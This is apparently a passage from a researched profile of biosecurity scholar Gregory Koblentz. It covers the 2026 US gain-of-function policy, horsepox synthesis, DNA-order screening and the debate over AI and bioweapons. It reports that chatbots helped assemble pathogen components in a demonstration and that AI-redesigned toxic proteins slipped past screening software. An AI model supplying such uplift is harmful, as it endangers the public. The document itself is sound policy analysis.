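Their case is strongest on private research, where the rules have an obvious gap. Their case for consolidating oversight in one agency is weaker. They gave reasons to expect better coordination, but no evidence that countries with a single regulator have fewer accidents.

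### Executive Order 14292 and the 2026 policy

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on such work. Koblentz criticized the new approach that month. He and his co-authors had wanted to use the 2024 policy as the basis for a national system that also covered private laboratories.

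The White House missed its deadline, as Reason (2025) reported in September. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or better able to evade a vaccine.

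Research that could meet these conditions needs a review. The scientist and a committee at the institution first weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work from meeting the conditions. A single government-wide board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern.

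Even some supporters of tighter rules worried that vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, because the policy explains what it means for research to "have the potential" for a dangerous outcome but does not define "substantial risk." The difference between the two can decide whether an experiment is reviewed or banned.

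The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, objected to the substance, warning that shutting down several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

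The policy includes part of what Koblentz wanted. One board is now responsible for reviewing risky proposals for every funding agency, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set the board up and can reject its advice, so it is less independent than he proposed. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, which would probably leave out a company like the one in Reedley. The U.S. government acknowledged that reaching all private research would take a new law. Under the 2023 scorecard, the United States would still lose four points for not having such a law.

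A narrower bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would create a board to review high-risk research by federal grantees. It cleared a Senate committee 11 to 2 and was awaiting a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

NIH is rewriting its biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed extending them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, with lighter requirements for low-risk work. That resembles the sliding scale in Koblentz's plan, but NIH would still both fund and oversee the research.

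Much of the new gain-of-function policy depends on details that agencies must still supply. They had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadlines. The 2025 suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the board are in place. Gillum and Moritz have tried to influence the details. In September they asked scientists and biosafety staff to comment on a draft paper on implementing the policy, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

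## How did he come to AI and biological weapons, and what has he said?

Koblentz has spent much of his career studying whether new technology makes unconventional weapons easier to obtain, but he seems to have turned to AI late. His CV, published by George Mason University, lists well over a hundred articles, reports and talks up to October 2023, and none of the titles mentions AI. He approached the subject through synthetic biology, genome editing and software for controlling chemicals. Several of his co-authors went further and wrote about AI or tested it. It is hard to find a direct statement from him on how much AI adds to the biological threat.

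### New technologies and the Security Council

His interest in the question goes back at least to November 2005, when he gave a talk at MIT on the security implications of "personalized biotechnologies." In 2011 he spoke at an FBI workshop on synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms.

He briefed the Security Council on August 23, 2016, about what advances in science and technology meant for Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004. The resolution requires every UN member to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control the relevant materials and exports. That February, he had addressed the committee that monitors the resolution.

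The resolution depends on governments knowing what to guard. That is easier when a weapon requires a rare material than when someone can order the ingredients from a company or download the instructions.

Koblentz returned to the theme in 2020 in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of CBRN Terrorism*, an article in *The Washington Quarterly* about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism. The following year he spoke about drones in March and synthetic biology in August, and in October he spoke at the South Korean embassy about emerging technology and CBRN terrorism in general.

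### Horsepox and genome editing

His most sustained criticism of a single project concerned the synthesis of horsepox virus, a close relative of the smallpox virus. In 2017, the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had made the virus from synthetic DNA as part of an effort to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz presented the case to a National Academies committee that May and published an article about it in the journal *Health Security* in August.

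He argued that smallpox had not returned since its eradication because the virus was extremely hard to get and there were effective vaccines and drugs. He worried most that making such viruses would become routine, as laboratories around the world learned the techniques for good reasons and their staff became able to recreate smallpox too. He wanted governments, international organizations and the companies that sell DNA to strengthen their safeguards before that happened.

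In a second article, published in *mSphere* in 2018, he questioned whether the project was worth the risk. He found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker, and objected that a private company could sponsor such work without appropriate oversight. He later cited this gap in the rules as a central argument for a national agency. In February 2020, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published another article by him on the subject, "A Biotech Firm Made a Smallpox-Like Virus on Purpose. Nobody Seems to Care."

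Advisers to the World Health Organization had concluded by 2015 that recreating smallpox was feasible. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the experiment gave away a secret, but it does not address Koblentz's point about how many people would acquire the skill.

He was more positive about genome editing, which lets scientists change an organism's DNA at chosen places. From 2017 to 2018 he worked on a joint George Mason and Stanford study with the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick, the biosecurity scholar Megan Palmer and others. The researchers wrote working papers on assessing the risks of biotechnology and options for governing it, and then a final report, *Editing Biosecurity*. They treated CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, as one example of a broader change in biotechnology, and looked for ways to manage the risks without giving up the benefits.

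In 2021 Koblentz, Kirkpatrick, Palmer and the biochemist Kyle Watters published a review of what CRISPR could do for global health security. They expected the technology's overall effect to be strongly positive because it could speed up the diagnosis of infections and the development of vaccines and treatments. So Koblentz does not object to every powerful new tool; he objected to the horsepox project because he thought it offered too little benefit for its risk.

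### Screening DNA and chemicals

Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Many suppliers screen voluntarily, but screening costs money, and competitors that do not screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery.

In September 2021, Koblentz argued in the *Sacramento Business Journal* for a California bill that would have made screening compulsory for companies selling synthetic genes in the state. The headline presented the bill as good for both the biotechnology industry and public health. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Koblentz's 2023 laboratory scorecard showed that very few countries required such screening.

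His work on chemicals addresses a similar problem. He has worked with the chemist Stefano Costanzi and Richard Cupitt of the Stimson Center on using cheminformatics, software that represents and compares chemical structures, to help officials enforce export controls. Shippers may identify a chemical by any of its many names or registry numbers, and some control lists cover whole families of chemicals without naming every member. A customs officer can use the software to check a chemical's structure and determine whether the rules apply.

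The three also argued for controlling more chemicals by family, because a list of individual chemicals can miss a close relative of a listed one. Costanzi and Koblentz applied this to Novichoks, the nerve agents used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. In 2023 the three proposed the same approach for the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls.

Koblentz worked on a biological counterpart that year. With eight co-authors, led by the microbiologist Gene Godbold, he wrote an article on labeling genetic sequences by what they do. Such labels could help reviewers judge an experiment by its likely effects as well as the organism's name.

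This part of his work probably matters most for AI. A biological design tool, an AI system trained on biological data that proposes molecules or sequences, can produce something that resembles nothing on a list of known threats. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this problem in a 2025 *Science* paper and found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that updates to the software caught most of them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for "adaptive" synthesis screening, better testing of AI models, and better microbial forensics.

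### Co-authors who work on AI

In December 2020, Koblentz and 17 co-authors published an article in *Nature Communications* on genetic engineering attribution, which means working out from an organism's DNA who probably modified it. They discussed methods that use machine learning to recognize patterns typical of particular laboratories. They argued that investigators could develop these methods into a forensic tool that would help identify attackers and might deter some of them.

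Two of his co-authors, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, were then studying AI governance at Oxford. Leung later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. The article connects Koblentz to AI policy only weakly, since people on an 18-author paper may hardly work together. It fits more closely with his earlier research. He had written two articles on microbial forensics with the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker in 2009 and 2010, and attribution was one of the weak points in his account of deterrence.

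His connection to Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, is much closer. The two wrote an article in 2021 on the risk that research on new kinds of vaccine could also help people engineer viruses. They saw relatively little such risk in RNA vaccines and suggested favoring them for that reason. Koblentz's CV lists four other papers he co-wrote with Sandbrink, including one on the dual-use risks of the rush into pandemic research after COVID-19.

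*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which Koblentz did not co-write, separated two kinds of risk. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could provide information and laboratory guidance that people with little training previously lacked. Biological design tools could help skilled people make agents worse than existing pathogens. Combining the two might put more dangerous agents within reach of more people. Sandbrink recommended testing models independently before release, considering limits on who can use the riskiest ones, and screening all DNA orders.

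Rocco Casagrande was also working on AI in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had hired his firm, Gryphon Scientific, to test Claude for biological risks. Early that year he took a small container of test tubes to the White House to show officials what a chatbot could help someone assemble. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* opens with this episode. A *New York Times* article carried by MIT Media Lab, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, probably describes the same demonstration. In that account, Kevin Esvelt, another of Koblentz's co-authors, asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen, packed the unassembled pieces in a box and had a colleague take it to a White House meeting.

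Two months after their *New York Times* article, Koblentz and Casagrande testified at the same House hearing, according to the Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Biosafety of Risky Research* (2023). In October they published a journal article on overseeing research with potential pandemic pathogens. Koblentz almost certainly knew about the chatbot work, but that doesn't show what he thought of it.

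In March 2022, Filippa Lentzos and three scientists reported that drug-discovery software could also propose highly toxic chemicals. Koblentz was not an author.

### His own statements

Koblentz has spoken prominently about biological risks several times since chatbots became popular, but mainly on subjects other than AI. The Pandora Report (2023) described his House testimony as a presentation of the Global BioLabs findings. In June 2024, he told senators that the United States was not ready enough for a biological incident or pandemic "regardless of its origin," George Mason University reported. His May 2025 interview with the *Bulletin* was about gain-of-function policy, according to the university.

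He may have discussed AI in passing on these occasions, or in talks and classes. But there is no well-known article or testimony in which he says how large the risk from AI is, whom AI would help most, or which safeguards AI companies should adopt.

The *Pandora Report*, which Koblentz edits, often covers AI. In September 2025 it described the first viruses designed by AI and President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, noting that Trump had given few details. An April 2026 issue advertised a NATO workshop on AI and biotechnology whose organizers wanted assessments that avoid "both underestimation and overstatement." By September 2026 the publication had what looked like a regular section on AI and biosecurity. This coverage shows that Koblentz's program takes the subject seriously, but it is poor evidence of his own opinion because most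 of the items summarize other people's work.

His older arguments about inspections give some reason to doubt the verification plan. AI might find suspicious patterns in trade records or satellite images, but it would still have to infer a government's intentions from ambiguous evidence.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

His colleague Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the deputy director of the biodefense program, has a much clearer public position. She thinks the "de-skilling" narrative, the idea that AI will let people with little training do what once required experts, overestimates AI. The Pandora Report (2026) featured her article on this narrative in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*.

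Her argument extends the point about tacit knowledge she developed in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares past weapons programs. People learned the necessary skills over years in the laboratory, usually beside someone who already had them. Programs also needed stable teams and managers who encouraged specialists to share what they knew. Secrecy hindered all of this by keeping people apart. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but it cannot give a group hands-on laboratory skill or good management.

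In April 2022, George Mason University reported Koblentz's warning that people could use AI drug design to make weapons. At a National Academies event in March 2025, he called for "more nuanced assessments of emerging technologies," according to George Mason University's *Schar School Professor Highlights Biological Weapons Treaty at National Academies Panel*.

Koblentz has also taken tacit knowledge seriously. In 2014 he gave a talk on its role in Soviet nuclear assistance to China and published "Beyond Technology," a review of a book by Kathleen Vogel, another leading advocate of this approach. His horsepox argument depends on tacit knowledge, since he feared the spread of trained people more than the spread of a recipe. He and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may therefore disagree less about AI than his early description of the technical obstacles as surmountable suggests.

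Recent evidence has weakened part of her case, because at least some supposedly tacit knowledge can evidently be put into words. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, meant to cover knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

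Doing laboratory work is still harder than answering questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either an LLM or only the internet. About 5 percent of the LLM group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core series, so the LLMs gave no clear advantage overall. The LLM group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The trial is the most direct support for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position, but it tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

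Design tools have also advanced quickly. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, a March 2025 National Academies report on AI and biosecurity looked at designing molecules such as toxins, modifying known pathogens and creating new viruses. The report concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. According to the Pandora Report, they started from a simple, safe template, selected 302 of the thousands of designs the AI produced, and found about 16 that worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and experts made and tested them, so the result is little evidence of what a novice could do. Guerra (2026) nevertheless argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building several layers of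 defense before AI-enabled weapons are clearly feasible.

Evidence from actual users also points to skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users sought Claude's help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the users had hidden which countries they were in. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes them as scientists and notes that Anthropic blocked the chats even though no law required it to. Five cases found by one company cannot show how common such requests are, and research that could support a weapon does not prove that a weapons program exists.

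Scientists like these may already have the training, colleagues and laboratories that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential, so her argument is more reassuring about lone amateurs than about governments.
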